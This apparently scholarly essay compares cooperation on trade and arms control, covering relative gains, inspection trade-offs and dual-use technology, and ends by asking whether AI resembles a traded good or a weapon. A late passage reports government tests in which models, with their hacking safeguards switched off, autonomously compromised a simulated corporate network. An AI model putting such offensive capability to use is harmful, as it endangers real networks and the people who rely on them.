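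Suppose two states each hold territory worth 10, and a war would give the winner all 20 but each side would lose c in the fighting. At even odds, war is worth 10 − c to either state, so neither attacks. A trade deal then brings the first state 3 and the second 5, and the second uses its lead to build an army with a 70 per cent chance of winning. War is now worth 14 − c to the second state. If c is 2, it attacks, and the first state can expect only 4 from territory that had been worth 10, a loss of twice what it gained from trade. If c is 5, the second state is better off at peace and the first keeps its 3. The same unequal deal can therefore be harmless or dangerous, depending on how much each side would lose by fighting.

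This brings the debate back to the balance between offence and defence. When an attack would badly hurt the attacker and probably fail, states can more safely let a rival grow richer. Mearsheimer doubted that such conditions are common, and complained that Powell gave no historical examples. He noted that the superpowers competed intensely during the Cold War even though nuclear weapons made conquest nearly impossible. This is a fair objection to any claim that rivalry ends when war would be very destructive, but it is weaker against the narrower claim that rivals have more room to trade when neither can gain by attacking.

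Mearsheimer also complained that both replies rely on realist ideas and give institutions nothing to do. He had a point about where the ideas came from. For comparing trade with arms, though, it matters more that each reply makes the strength of the obstacle depend on circumstances that can arise in both economics and security.

### Mearsheimer against Keohane and Martin

Mearsheimer thought that economic and military issues could not be separated once states cared about relative gains. If cheating were the only obstacle to cooperation, he wrote, institutionalists could reasonably claim that their theory worked for trade and not for arms. But armed strength depends heavily on the size of a country's economy, so a government that fears for its security must also care who gains more from trade.

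Keohane and Martin rejected the line too, though not because of relative gains. They wanted scholars to ask when relative gains matter. They made Snidal's argument sound more optimistic than it was, saying that relative gains were unlikely to have much effect when the possible absolute gains are large, or in any setting with more than two states. The claim about more than two states is too strong, given Snidal's concession about small numbers and unequal powers.

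They also argued that institutions can help when states disagree over how to divide the gains. In many negotiations nobody wants to cheat, but several agreements are possible and each side prefers a different one. For example, two countries might be choosing a common technical standard. If both adopt the first country's standard, it gets 4 and the other gets 2. If both adopt the second country's, the payoffs are reversed, and if they fail to agree, both get 0. Neither would secretly abandon a shared standard, because it would then get nothing.

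In this game, a moderate concern for relative gains does not prevent agreement. The country that gives way values the common standard at 2 when k is 0, at 1 when k is 0.5, and at 0 when k is 1. It prefers no common standard only when k exceeds 1. Snidal likewise found that relative gains were much less important when the original game was not a Prisoner's Dilemma.

Keohane and Martin thought an institution could help by making one possible agreement the obvious choice, and by showing its members who was gaining. An alliance might publish its members' military spending and capabilities, for example, so that none feared the others were quietly getting ahead. An institution could also even out the gains over time. Their argument seems plausible among states that expect a roughly fair division. Between rivals, better figures may only confirm that one side is pulling ahead, and an institution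 would then need a way to compensate the loser.

Mearsheimer wanted evidence that institutions had enabled cooperation that fear of cheating would otherwise have prevented. He thought Keohane's study of the International Energy Agency, which oil-consuming countries set up in 1974, did not provide it. The agency failed in the oil crisis of 1979, though Keohane credited it with a minor success in 1980. Fear of cheating does not seem to have caused the failure. The agency's members were friendly democracies dealing with an economic issue, so those conditions are not always enough for cooperation.

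Lisa Martin's study of the 1982 Falklands War has the opposite combination, a war and an economic institution. Britain wanted the other members of the European Community to continue their sanctions against Argentina after the fighting began. It won their support partly by making concessions on the Community's budget and farm policy. Mearsheimer replied that nobody had feared cheating, that neither side had given up much and that Britain could have made such deals without the Community. These points weaken the case as proof that institutions are necessary, but it still shows friendly governments using an economic body to settle a question about a war. That would be odd if the issue alone decided where cooperation was possible.

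As Keohane and Martin noted, Mearsheimer predicted in 1990 that NATO might disintegrate without a Soviet threat. Five years later it was preparing to admit new members. An alliance can evidently outlast the common enemy that may have helped create it.

Jervis (2003), in *Realism, Neoliberalism, and Cooperation*, an essay first published in 1999, later argued that the schools disagreed less than their quarrels implied. In his view, institutionalists see more potential cooperation that states have failed to achieve than realists do, rather than more cooperation in the world. The schools disagree over how much conflict is unnecessary, meaning that some available agreement would have suited both sides. He also noticed that realists mostly studied war and security while institutionalists mostly studied economics and the environment, so some of the contrast between their conclusions came from their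 choice of subject.

Inspection can help two states that distrust each other but not two whose goals really conflict, so what governments should do depends on which problem they face. Stein (1990) argued in *Why Nations Cooperate* that realists and liberals reach opposite conclusions from largely the same assumptions, and that scholars should study the circumstances in which states deal with each other.

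### Trade and the partner's army

Joanne Gowa, an American political scientist, made the identity of the trading partner central to the explanation. Trade lets a country use its workers and capital more efficiently, and its government can turn some of the extra wealth into military power. That power affects its trading partner's security. Gowa called this a security externality, borrowing the economists' word for a side effect that buyers and sellers ignore. The side effect is positive when allies trade, because they benefit from each other's strength. It is negative when enemies trade, so a government may have reason to block a sale that both companies want.

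In the repeated game, the minimum δ can depend on whether a state trades with an ally or a rival. Holding the other payoffs fixed, if trade with an ally adds 1 to the reward for mutual cooperation, R rises from 3 to 4 and the minimum δ falls from 0.50 to 0.25. If the security loss from trade with a rival subtracts 1, R falls to 2 and the minimum δ rises to 0.75. If that loss exceeds 2, R falls below P and the two states are in Deadlock.

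Gowa and Mansfield (1993), in *Power Politics and International Trade*, tested the idea on trade between major powers over eighty years, starting in 1905. After accounting for other influences on trade, such as the size of the economies and the distance between them, they found that allies traded more with each other than non-allies did. The effect was large and statistically significant, and it was stronger when two superpowers dominated the world than when several great powers competed. They had expected this because states with few alternative partners are less likely to change sides, so a country that enriches its ally runs less risk of strengthening a future enemy.

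Later results were less consistent. According to the summary in poliscidata's *Contrasting Theories*, a study of major-power trade from 1907 to 1990 found that shared interests and joint democracy increased trade, but alliances did not have the expected effect. *Defense Pacts and International Trade* offers an explanation. An ally's extra strength helps a country only if the ally has promised to fight for it, so a treaty that promises only neutrality or consultation should not encourage trade in the same way. The paper therefore analyses defence pacts separately from weaker agreements.

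Researchers cannot assign alliances at random. Countries that already like and trust each other tend both to sign treaties and to trade, so some of the apparent effect of alliances in these studies may come from the friendship behind them. This makes it hard to estimate the effect of the treaty itself, but it is much less of a problem for the claim that political relations affect trade, since shared interests and defence commitments are both part of political relations.

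The type of product matters too. Gowa and Mansfield's *Alliances, Imperfect Markets, and Major-Power Trade* (2004) deals with goods that become cheaper to make in large quantities. A firm may have to build a costly factory before it can serve a foreign market, and the foreign government can then raise its tariffs when the firm has no good alternative. Fear of this may stop the firm from investing, but good political relations between the two countries make the investment safer.

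Dependence on trade can give one country power over another even if the trade makes neither army stronger. *International Power* (2025) measures how unequally pairs of countries have depended on imports from each other over the past twenty years, giving more weight to goods that are hard to replace. The country that could more easily do without the trade can threaten to cut it off. Dividing the profits equally would not remove this danger, because one country might still lose much more than the other if the trade stopped.

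### The same good, a different buyer

The usual comparison between trade and arms involves different kinds of partners as well as different subjects. GATT's leading members were American allies, and the Soviet Union never joined, while the main nuclear arms talks took place between enemies. Some of the apparent advantage of economic issues is therefore probably due to friendship between the parties.

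The issue still matters, even when the rival is the same. During the 1970s the United States sold large amounts of grain to the Soviet Union but refused to sell it advanced computers, because the Soviet army could do much more with a computer than with wheat. American companies sold computers to Western Europe and Japan without the same objection. Whether the United States allowed a sale depended on what the buyer could do with the product and whether the United States had reason to fear that use.

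Whether an issue is "economic" therefore depends on the relationship between the countries as well as on the subject. When an American company sells AI chips to a data centre in an allied country, the sale is ordinary trade. The two governments may argue about subsidies or market share, but neither expects the other to use the computing power against it. In a rival country, the same chips might train models for the armed forces, which gives the seller's government a reason to restrict the sale even if the buyer would honour the contract. The US government has used this reasoning to limit chip exports to China.

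A rival's gains are just as threatening when trade ministries handle the negotiations instead of defence ministries. Governments may do better to look for exchanges that give the rival little military power, as the superpowers did with grain. Even among allies, trade in chips is not always a purely commercial matter. If one ally might resell the chips to the rival, the others have to care about its export rules, as CoCom members did with computers.

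## Does the historical record bear the argument out?

Rivals have seldom agreed to limit their weapons, as Jervis and Lipson's argument implies. But friendly states have signed hundreds of military agreements, and governments have also abandoned important commitments on trade. The record therefore supports the argument much better for arms control between rivals than for security cooperation in general.

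### Counting agreements

In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, the date of the earliest one she identified. That is fewer than one a year, only somewhat more frequent than wars between states. Her broad definition includes demilitarised zones and terms that victors imposed, such as the Treaty of Versailles, so a count of agreements that both sides freely accepted would be lower.

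Governments have signed far more economic agreements in much less time, according to lists from the World Trade Organization and the UN's trade and development agency. But military agreements are common too. The political scientist Brandon Kinne collected data on bilateral defence cooperation agreements, which cover activities such as joint exercises, arms purchases, shared research and the exchange of classified information. Most of the partners are on friendly terms.

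| Kind of agreement | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| Bilateral investment treaties | More than 2,000 in force |
| Regional trade agreements | More than 350 in force |
| Bilateral defence cooperation agreements | Nearly 1,000 in force when Kinne wrote in 2018 |
| Arms control agreements | About 225 signed since 1713 |

These totals are only a rough guide, since they count a minor bilateral treaty the same as GATT. The contrast between the two kinds of military agreement is more informative, because it shows that military subject matter alone cannot explain why agreement is difficult. When two friendly armies train together, the security externality is positive, whereas a state that gives up a weapon has to worry about what its rival has kept.

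### The danger of being inspected

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) uses military spending to show how much is at stake. It studies three periods of military rivalry in which governments reached few agreements to restrain arming. Together, these periods account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. This figure doesn't measure how often governments tried to reach such agreements.

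The usual explanation for why security cooperation is harder, and one of Lipson's, is that states fear secret cheating. Coe and Vaynman think this is incomplete, because a government can prove that it is not arming by letting its rival's inspectors in. With enough access, the inspectors would catch any cheating at once, and the rival could respond just as it would have without a treaty. A fuller explanation would also have to account for why governments refuse that access.

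Coe and Vaynman argue that inspectors learn more than whether the other side is complying. A visit to confirm that a base holds no banned missiles may also show how to attack the base. For an agreement to work, monitoring must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. They call this tension the transparency-security trade-off.

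In one model, a state may arm while another watches and can respond with war or its own build-up. If the watching state's spies and satellites are good enough, no inspectors are needed. Otherwise, the first state has to open itself to inspection. Detection must be more likely if a secret programme could succeed quickly or would bring a large military advantage, and it is harder when the weapon closely resembles civilian goods.

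A simplified example, with numbers that are not from their article, shows how the two requirements can conflict. Suppose a state would gain 6 from a secret build-up and lose 4 if its rival caught it. It will comply if the chance of detection is at least 0.6. The agreement is worth 10 to the rival, which could get 7 by attacking without information from inspections. If every ten-point rise in the percentage chance of detection adds 0.4 to the value of an attack, the rival will keep the agreement as long as that chance is no higher than 0.75. Both sides will then keep the agreement if the chance is between 0.6 and 0.75. If inspections are more revealing and every ten points add 0.6, the upper limit falls to 0.5, and no level of inspection can both deter cheating and avoid prompting an attack.

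The model has the surprising implication that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, the two sides could always reach an agreement, however decisive the weapon. This assumes that near-perfect inspection is possible and cheap, which is doubtful for small or easily hidden weapons. Still, the model improves on the simpler argument about S and the detection lag. Inspection can reduce both, but in security it may also reveal information that makes a state easier to attack. Trade rarely has this problem, because a government that discloses its subsidies may face complaints but does not expose its country to invasion.

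### Iraq, the interwar powers and the superpowers

After the Gulf War of 1991, the United Nations sent inspectors to confirm that Iraq had given up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes. Iraq had suspended them by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended, but it still obstructed inspectors at the places where they could have learned most. Saddam Hussein's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them, and the security office that concealed the weapons programmes also protected him.

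His fears were reasonable, since the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. In recordings of his meetings, officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. American leaders mostly took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq still had weapons to hide, and the United States invaded in 2003.

Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off there would have been no war, which goes further than the evidence allows. Removing Saddam had been official American policy since 1998, and proof that he had disarmed might not have changed it. They also cite the Iraq Survey Group as evidence that thorough inspection was feasible, but that group searched the country after the invasion, when Saddam could no longer stop it. The case is better evidence that a government that has disarmed may still have good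 reason to keep inspectors out.

The interwar negotiations allow a cleaner comparison because the same governments discussed several kinds of weapon in the same years. The Washington and London naval treaties limited large warships without inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident that it would soon hear of a new one. No such agreement covered armies or aircraft. Civilian aircraft factories could switch to making bombers, and conscription gave France trained mechanics whom its air force could call up in an emergency.

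France wanted inspections to keep Germany militarily inferior. Britain refused them, partly because its own stocks of war material had "dwindled to a dangerously low level". If the French had discovered this, they might have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend them against Germany. The Americans worried that inspections would teach Japan too much about the defences of the Philippines. The rivals probably limited battleships but not bombers because battleships were easier to observe. Rivalry cannot explain the difference, since the rivals were the same throughout.

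The superpowers recognised the trade-off from the start of the Cold War. In 1951 the CIA warned that more thorough inspections would leave the Soviet Union less room for concealment but expose more American secrets, according to an estimate quoted in the online appendix to Coe and Vaynman's article. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on both sides' missiles and bombers, with inspectors to check it. The Soviet Union rejected inspections, and American officials privately decided that they did not want Soviet inspectors in some of their own factories either. In 1972 the two countries signed SALT I, which relied on satellites to verify compliance. The agreement limited launchers rather than missiles because satellites could count launchers more reliably.

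While satellites improved, the balance of weapons also changed. In 1964 the Soviet Union had fewer weapons than the United States, so a freeze would have left it behind even if inspectors could verify compliance. The record of rejected proposals is also misleading in places. American negotiators sometimes asked for inspections that their own government would not have accepted, because they expected Moscow to refuse and take the blame.

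The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 did require inspectors, because it banned missiles on mobile launchers that satellites could easily miss. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and place, then concluded that it could not accept such inspections itself. Negotiators settled on access to only one production facility, where a sensor could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders also decided that their military's secrecy was protecting incompetence more than strength. They were already rethinking their broader policy towards the West, so the safer inspection method was probably only one reason for the agreement.

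### What governments write into treaties

The American political scientist Barbara Koremenos studied the terms of 234 agreements, which she drew at random from those registered with the United Nations. Koremenos (2012), in *What's Left Out and Why?*, reports how many contain formal punishments for breaking them:

| Issue area | Agreements in the sample | Share with formal punishments |
|---|---|---|
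| Economics | 103 | 46% |
| Environment | 43 | 9% |
| Human rights | 41 | 44% |
| Security | 47 | 17% |

She sampled each issue area separately, so the sample sizes don't reflect how common each kind of agreement is. Her economic agreements come from four UN subject headings: monetary matters, investment, finance and agricultural commodities. Trade in general is not among them, so the figures are a poor guide to tariff agreements.

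Economic agreements are more than twice as likely as security agreements to contain formal punishments. The gap remains after Koremenos accounts for whether members had an incentive to cheat. She suggests that economic punishments are easier to carry out because they can benefit the states that impose them, as in the international coffee agreements. Punishing a military rival is usually expensive and may be dangerous. The 17 per cent figure for security agreements may be too high, since she counts a right to complain to the UN Security Council as a formal punishment, and its five permanent members can veto any action against themselves.

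States that break a treaty can be punished even if the treaty has no punishment clause. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries gave up nuclear weapons but kept access to civilian nuclear technology, contains no formal punishments, but the Security Council has imposed sanctions on Iran for violating it. Koremenos argues that states sometimes leave punishments out of treaties to keep their options open.

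Monitoring follows a different pattern. Koremenos (2016) finds in *The Continent of International Law* that just over half of the agreements in the sample provide for monitoring. International organisations have a formal role in monitoring 63 per cent of the disarmament agreements, but less than a quarter of other security agreements. States thus arrange outside monitoring most often where a hidden violation could do most harm. This fits Lipson's emphasis on monitoring, and it would be hard to explain if governments thought institutions were useless against rivals.

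Koremenos (2007) found in *If Only Half of International Agreements Have Dispute Resolution Provisions* that about half of the agreements studied contain some procedure for settling disputes. Less than a third of the environmental agreements have one, and the share is about twice as high for human rights agreements. Most agreements also let members withdraw. More than 80 per cent of the economic ones have a fixed end date, compared with just over half of the environmental ones. Governments evidently want a way out of economic commitments too, so an expiry date alone is not a sign of military distrust.

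In an earlier version of the sample, with 145 agreements, Koremenos (2009) found that states had an incentive to cheat in 29 per cent of economic agreements and 24 per cent of security agreements. *The COIL sample* (2016) warns that studying the WTO too closely can give the false impression that economic cooperation is always a Prisoner's Dilemma. On these figures, most signed agreements in both fields deal with other difficulties, such as uncertainty about future conditions. But the security share is based on only 25 agreements, and it excludes arms agreements that governments did not sign because they feared cheating.

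### When rivals do sign

Vaynman argues that governments become more likely to sign security agreements when they grow less sure what to expect from each other, often because of political change in one of the countries. Friendly governments may do without formal rules until a new leader or public unrest makes one of them doubt the other. They may then hedge by agreeing to exchange reports. Hostile governments expect cheating and sign nothing until political change gives them some reason to think they may be wrong. They may then risk an agreement before they trust each other, but only with strict monitoring.

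The earlier calculation about an uncertain partner shows how the second route could work. When S was −20, a government needed 57 per cent confidence in its partner to cooperate first. If inspections caught cheating early enough to raise S to −10, the required confidence would fall to about 41 per cent. A government that saw a 50 per cent chance of a reliable partner would then sign only with inspections, while one that saw a 10 per cent chance would refuse either way.

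Vaynman opens with a meeting in a Miami hotel in September 1987, where Ronald Reagan's advisers argued over whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate and how strictly the INF Treaty should check them. Soviet advisers had meanwhile been studying Reagan's falling popularity and the Iran-Contra scandal. The two governments signed the treaty that December. But countries change leaders far more often than they sign arms control agreements, so political change can only create an opportunity. The governments still have to find terms safe for both.

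Rivals have occasionally cooperated on security beyond a single treaty, as they did in the Concert of Europe. After the Napoleonic Wars, the great powers met to settle disputes and often passed up gains at one another's expense, because they expected the others to do the same. Jervis thought the system worked best from 1815 to 1823 and survived in a weaker form until the Crimean War. The powers had recently fought France for more than twenty years, and many of their leaders feared that another general war would bring revolution.

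The Concert also regulated conduct that everyone could see, such as territorial claims and military interventions, so the powers had little need for inspectors. Some statesmen, including Austria's foreign minister, Metternich, used it for narrower purposes. The Concert remains the best historical evidence that great powers can build a security institution, but it was exceptional. Jervis refused to put American-Soviet relations in the same category because he thought the superpowers' restraint merely reflected their power and interests.

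### Broken promises on trade and arms

Economic cooperation can collapse too. In 1930 the United States raised tariffs on a wide range of imports, and several trading partners retaliated. The value of world trade fell by about two-thirds between 1929 and 1934, although falling prices and incomes caused much of the drop. Retaliation, which should have deterred new tariffs, helped spread them. But the countries hurt by the tariffs could still bargain. In 1934 Congress allowed the president to negotiate reciprocal tariff cuts, and after the war GATT extended this approach to many countries at once.

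The paralysis of the WTO's Appellate Body shows that even a well-developed institution can lose one of its main functions. The United States objected to the body's rulings and blocked the appointment of new members. By December 2019, too few remained to hear new appeals. A government that lost a case could then prevent a final ruling by appealing to a body that could not act. In 2020, the European Union, China and other members created a substitute appeals process for disputes among themselves, and the WTO's other rules stayed in force. Members lost much of their protection against cheating, but none faced a sudden or irreversible loss.

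Cheating on arms control has not always been disastrous either. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, point out that the Soviet Union encrypted missile test data in violation of SALT II and built a radar that broke the 1972 treaty on missile defence. The United States complained, but went on to negotiate the INF Treaty and START I, which reduced long-range nuclear weapons. It could do so safely because neither violation threatened its ability to retaliate after an attack.

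Arms agreements are still hard to replace. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads and allowed inspections. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during its war in Ukraine, but said it would respect the limits. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 because its terms allowed only one extension, which the two governments had used in 2021. Since the expiry was not a defection, their failure to negotiate a successor is better evidence for Jervis and Lipson than the end date.

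### The agreements that nobody signed

Treaty collections omit the bargains that governments rejected because they expected cheating. Suppose governments consider 100 trade bargains and 100 arms bargains, and sign only those they think their partners are about 90 per cent likely to keep. If 60 trade bargains and 5 arms bargains meet that standard, and the governments have judged correctly, compliance will be about 90 per cent in both fields. Anyone who looked only at compliance would conclude that cooperating on arms was as easy as cooperating on trade.

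States may also comply with a treaty because it requires little beyond what they would have done anyway. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom made this objection in 1996 to scholars who took high compliance as proof of successful cooperation. Comparing economic and security agreements therefore requires looking separately at how many there are, how much they change what states do (their depth), and how well states comply with them.

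The numbers support Jervis and Lipson's argument, at least for rivals. The evidence is mixed on how much agreements change what states do. Successive trade negotiations cut the main industrial countries' average tariffs on manufactured goods from roughly 20 per cent after the Second World War to less than 5 per cent by the end of the century. But arms control can also bring large changes when states agree to it. Under the INF Treaty, the superpowers destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles.

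Neither economic nor security agreements have a clearly better compliance record. WTO members have brought more than 600 disputes since 1995, which suggests that governments often suspect each other of breaking trade rules but keep trading anyway. Egel and Vaynman reject the common view that states sign only the arms agreements they already intend to keep, and the Soviet violations support their position. Governments choose agreements based on expectations that can turn out to be wrong.

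Coe and Vaynman partly avoid the selection problem by examining failed negotiations as well as signed treaties. Their comparisons suggest that Jervis and Lipson were right about arms control between rivals, especially when a weapon cannot be observed from outside and inspections would reveal too much. The argument is much weaker for military cooperation among friends, and weaker still for weapons such as battleships, which even rivals could count from a distance.

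## Is AI closer to a traded good or to a weapon?

Some parts of AI are like traded goods, and others are like weapons. An agreement on technical standards would work much like other trade agreements, because a government could notice most violations quickly and would lose little from them. A limit on the most capable models would be closer to arms control, because a rival could break it in secret and might gain a great deal. Inspectors would also have to look inside systems that companies and armed forces both depend on.

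### When inspectors see too little or too much

Almost every military technology has some civilian use, so dual use alone cannot explain why governments have limited warships but not drones. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains the difference with two variables. The first, distinguishability, is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. It depends on what the equipment looks like, how its makers develop it, how its owners deploy it and how quickly they could convert it from one use to the other. Warships are easy to tell from merchant ships because they have large guns and heavy armour, but a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also produce material for bombs.

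Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, and it tends to rise as the technology gets cheaper. Inspectors need to see more when distinguishability is low, and high integration increases how much sensitive information they learn from what they see. Someone checking a limit on one kind of drone might learn the weaknesses of other drones with the same parts, or study unrelated equipment at the same base. At a civilian factory, the same inspector could learn trade secrets or note which machines could make weapons in a war.

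The two variables form four zones. Vaynman and Volpe sorted 24 technologies into them, covering everything they could identify that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons in the modern era. Some technologies changed zones as they developed, which produced 29 episodes in all:

| | Military use easy to distinguish | Military use hard to distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| **Low integration** | Few obstacles to agreement (2 episodes, including long-range rockets since 1970) | Governments need intrusive inspections but can often accept them (6 episodes, including nuclear technology) |
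| **High integration** | Inspections are risky but often unnecessary (16 episodes, including warships and aircraft) | Governments need intrusive inspections and cannot accept them (5 episodes, including cyber weapons) |

By their own assessment, 23 episodes strongly support the theory, one supports it moderately and five are neutral. The last zone, which they call the dead zone, contains motor vehicles, cyber weapons, biotechnology since 1953, space technology since 1970 and drones since 2006. Of these, only biotechnology produced an agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification arrangements.

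Five episodes is a small sample, and the one on motor vehicles is weak evidence. Vaynman and Volpe found that governments had considered limits on cyber weapons, drones and space weapons. For motor vehicles, they report only that no agreement exists, yet they count this as strong support. If no government ever wanted to limit motor vehicles, the lack of a treaty is not evidence about inspections.

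Space is a better test, because the technology changed while the rivals stayed the same. In the 1960s, military and civilian satellites looked different and did only a few jobs. The superpowers agreed in 1967 to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit, and relied on their own intelligence services to verify compliance. During the 1970s, spacecraft became much better at approaching and docking, and a craft that could repair a satellite could also sabotage one. When the two governments discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked that it cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans refused, but struggled to suggest how Moscow could confirm that the shuttle was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections could disclose too much about American activities in space.

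The United States and the Soviet Union held three sets of talks on anti-satellite weapons between 1978 and 1989, and all three failed. Yet the two governments signed the SALT II treaty in June 1979, while the first set was stalling, so hostility between them was not enough to prevent agreement.

Rockets moved in the opposite direction, which shows that a technology can leave the zone where it started. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and space flights. By the end of the decade it was putting missiles in underground silos, while its space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known sites. Vaynman and Volpe think this change, rather than better satellites, removed the dual-use problem from the SALT talks. Coe and Vaynman had put more weight on the satellites. Both could be right, since satellites can count silos only if silos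 look different from civilian launch pads.

Nuclear technology shows why integration matters. From outside, a civilian nuclear programme can be very hard to distinguish from the early stages of a weapons programme, but most countries have accepted inspectors. Inspecting a reactor reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft. When West German officials worried in 1967 that inspectors might steal industrial secrets for the Soviet Union, they meant nuclear secrets.

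### Is the forecast for AI sound?

Vaynman and Volpe forecast that attempts to control military AI will face insurmountable obstacles. They expect military and civilian systems to look alike, with any sign of their purpose hidden in the code. Inspectors would therefore need access to a system's inner workings, and its owner would fear exposing every other weapon or product that used similar AI. Because this trade-off between transparency and security is especially severe, they suggest that governments regulate conduct instead of capabilities.

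Vaynman and Volpe's data are less useful for predictions about AI than their confident forecast implies. The data set includes only technologies that can serve as weapons or carry them. It leaves out components such as microprocessors, technologies that improve other weapons, support functions such as communications, and manufacturing methods. But their forecast treats AI as a technology that enables many other capabilities, which is the kind they excluded. Some AI applications would qualify, including software that attacks networks, but most would not.

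They argue that including the excluded technologies would have made their results look stronger, because governments have never agreed to limit them, but they concede that governments had little to gain from such limits. Nobody feared electricity the way some governments fear advanced AI, so the lack of a treaty limiting it is a poor guide to AI. CoCom's embargo on computers may be the nearest precedent, but its members were keeping computers from a rival, not limiting their own.

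The forecast for AI is therefore an extrapolation. It may well be correct, because the reasoning about inspections does not depend on whether a technology is itself a weapon. The closest case in the data is cyber weapons, which are also software. Governments have discussed limiting them but have not reached an agreement. But a government that feared AI more than inspections might accept an agreement it would have rejected for drones.

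### From chips to deployment

AI is also too broad to have a single level of distinguishability. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) examined foundation models, which developers train on very large datasets and can adapt to many tasks. Hickey, who was at OpenAI, asked how easily an outsider could identify military use at four points: a model's inputs, its capabilities, the systems people build with it and how they deploy those systems.

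Among the inputs, algorithms reveal the least about a model's purpose, because developers use similar methods for every kind of model and keep the details secret. The initial training data reveal little more, because they are so general. The smaller data sets that developers use for fine-tuning, or further training for a particular job, are more revealing. For example, a model fine-tuned to spot missiles in satellite images has a fairly obvious purpose. But fine-tuning is cheap, so a developer could convert a civilian model to military use between two inspections.

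Computing power is the easiest input to observe. Only one company, ASML, makes the extreme ultraviolet machines used to manufacture the most advanced chips, and it has few customers. A large training run also uses enough electricity and water, and produces enough heat, that satellites and other sensors might detect it. None of this shows what the model is for. Hickey expected weapons in the field to use older and more durable chips, which could help outsiders recognise them. But a data centre that analyses intelligence or helps design weapons could use the same chips as any other.

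The more general a trained model is, the harder it is for outsiders to classify it as a traded good or a weapon, because abilities such as long-term planning are useful in both business and military strategy. Governments are also unsure what a rival's model can do, since even its developers have to test it to find out. Governments can often estimate a missile's range with much more confidence.

The purpose of military hardware is clearer than that of an AI model. Hickey's example is Aegis, an American missile-defence system designed to stop short- and medium-range missiles. Because it could do little against Russia's long-range missiles, the United States could deploy it as a defence against Iran without appearing to threaten Russia. A more general AI model might learn to predict the paths of longer-range missiles, but the hardware would still need changing to stop them. Hickey therefore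 thought states would find it more practical to limit weapons platforms than models.

Distinguishability at the point of deployment depends partly on how much civilian progress carries over to armed forces. Hickey describes this with a conversion rate, y/x, where an x per cent improvement in civilian capabilities leads to a y per cent improvement in military ones. If a 20 per cent improvement in civilian models improves military capabilities by 2 per cent, the rate is 0.1. When the rate is close to 1, almost any civilian advance is also a military one, so a rival has reason to fear it even if the developer's motives are purely commercial.

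In 2024 Hickey thought the rate was low, because armed forces had used foundation models very little and the models were too unreliable for many military jobs. Developers also earned most of their money from civilian customers. By contrast, Fairchild Semiconductor, an early chip maker, once got up to 95 per cent of its revenue from the military or NASA.

### The conversion rate in 2026

Recent tests suggest that the rate has risen sharply for hacking. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, gave it strong security controls and did not plant a way in. The institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) that the two OpenAI models had compromised the network without human help in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time.

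Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429. The cost matters for Vaynman and Volpe's theory because a capability that costs a few hundred dollars to use can spread widely.

The institute switched off the models' safeguards against hacking before the test. A company or government that controls such a model could do the same, so it would not need a separate weapons programme or factory, or a model trained for attacks. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the institute thinks hacking ability increasingly comes as a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy. If so, civilian and military development largely follow the same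 path.

The test is weaker evidence about how much damage an attack would do. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was defending the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Still, the institute considered the results consistent with OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models. A model can earn that rating by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world critical systems without human intervention. A government without such a model would have good reason to worry if a rival secretly had one.

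Armed forces are also using AI from commercial suppliers in war. The Maven Smart System, which runs on software from the American company Palantir, combines intelligence from many sources and helps commanders choose targets. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that it helped the United States and Israel strike more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours of the war that began on 28 February 2026. In June the US government acknowledged that it had used Grok, an AI model from Elon Musk's company that is also a consumer chatbot, to enable strikes on Iran. It acknowledged this in a federal lawsuit while defending Musk's data centre, according to *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran* (Akram-Boshar, 2026).

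### What makes an asset strategic

Armies also need boots and bread, but governments rarely treat either as a matter of national survival. In *The Logic of Strategic Assets* (2021), the political scientists Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe proposed a way to identify the goods that do need to be treated this way. They multiply three factors: the asset's economic or military importance; its externality, meaning the side effects that buyers and sellers ignore; and its nationalization, meaning how far those effects stay with one country and its allies instead of reaching its rivals too.

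Because the factors multiply, an asset that scores zero on any of them is not strategic. Bread is important, but bakers already have enough reason to make it. A published scientific discovery can have enormous effects that its author is never paid for, but rivals can read it too. This framework includes Gowa's security externality and adds a factor for whether a country can keep the benefit to itself.

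Ding and Dafoe also distinguish three ways such externalities arise. Some industries are so hard to enter that an early lead lasts. Some technologies spread benefits through the whole economy, as railways did. And some goods create dependence on a foreign supplier who could cut them off. Before 1914 Germany imported nitrates from Chile for fertiliser and explosives, and the British navy could stop the shipments.

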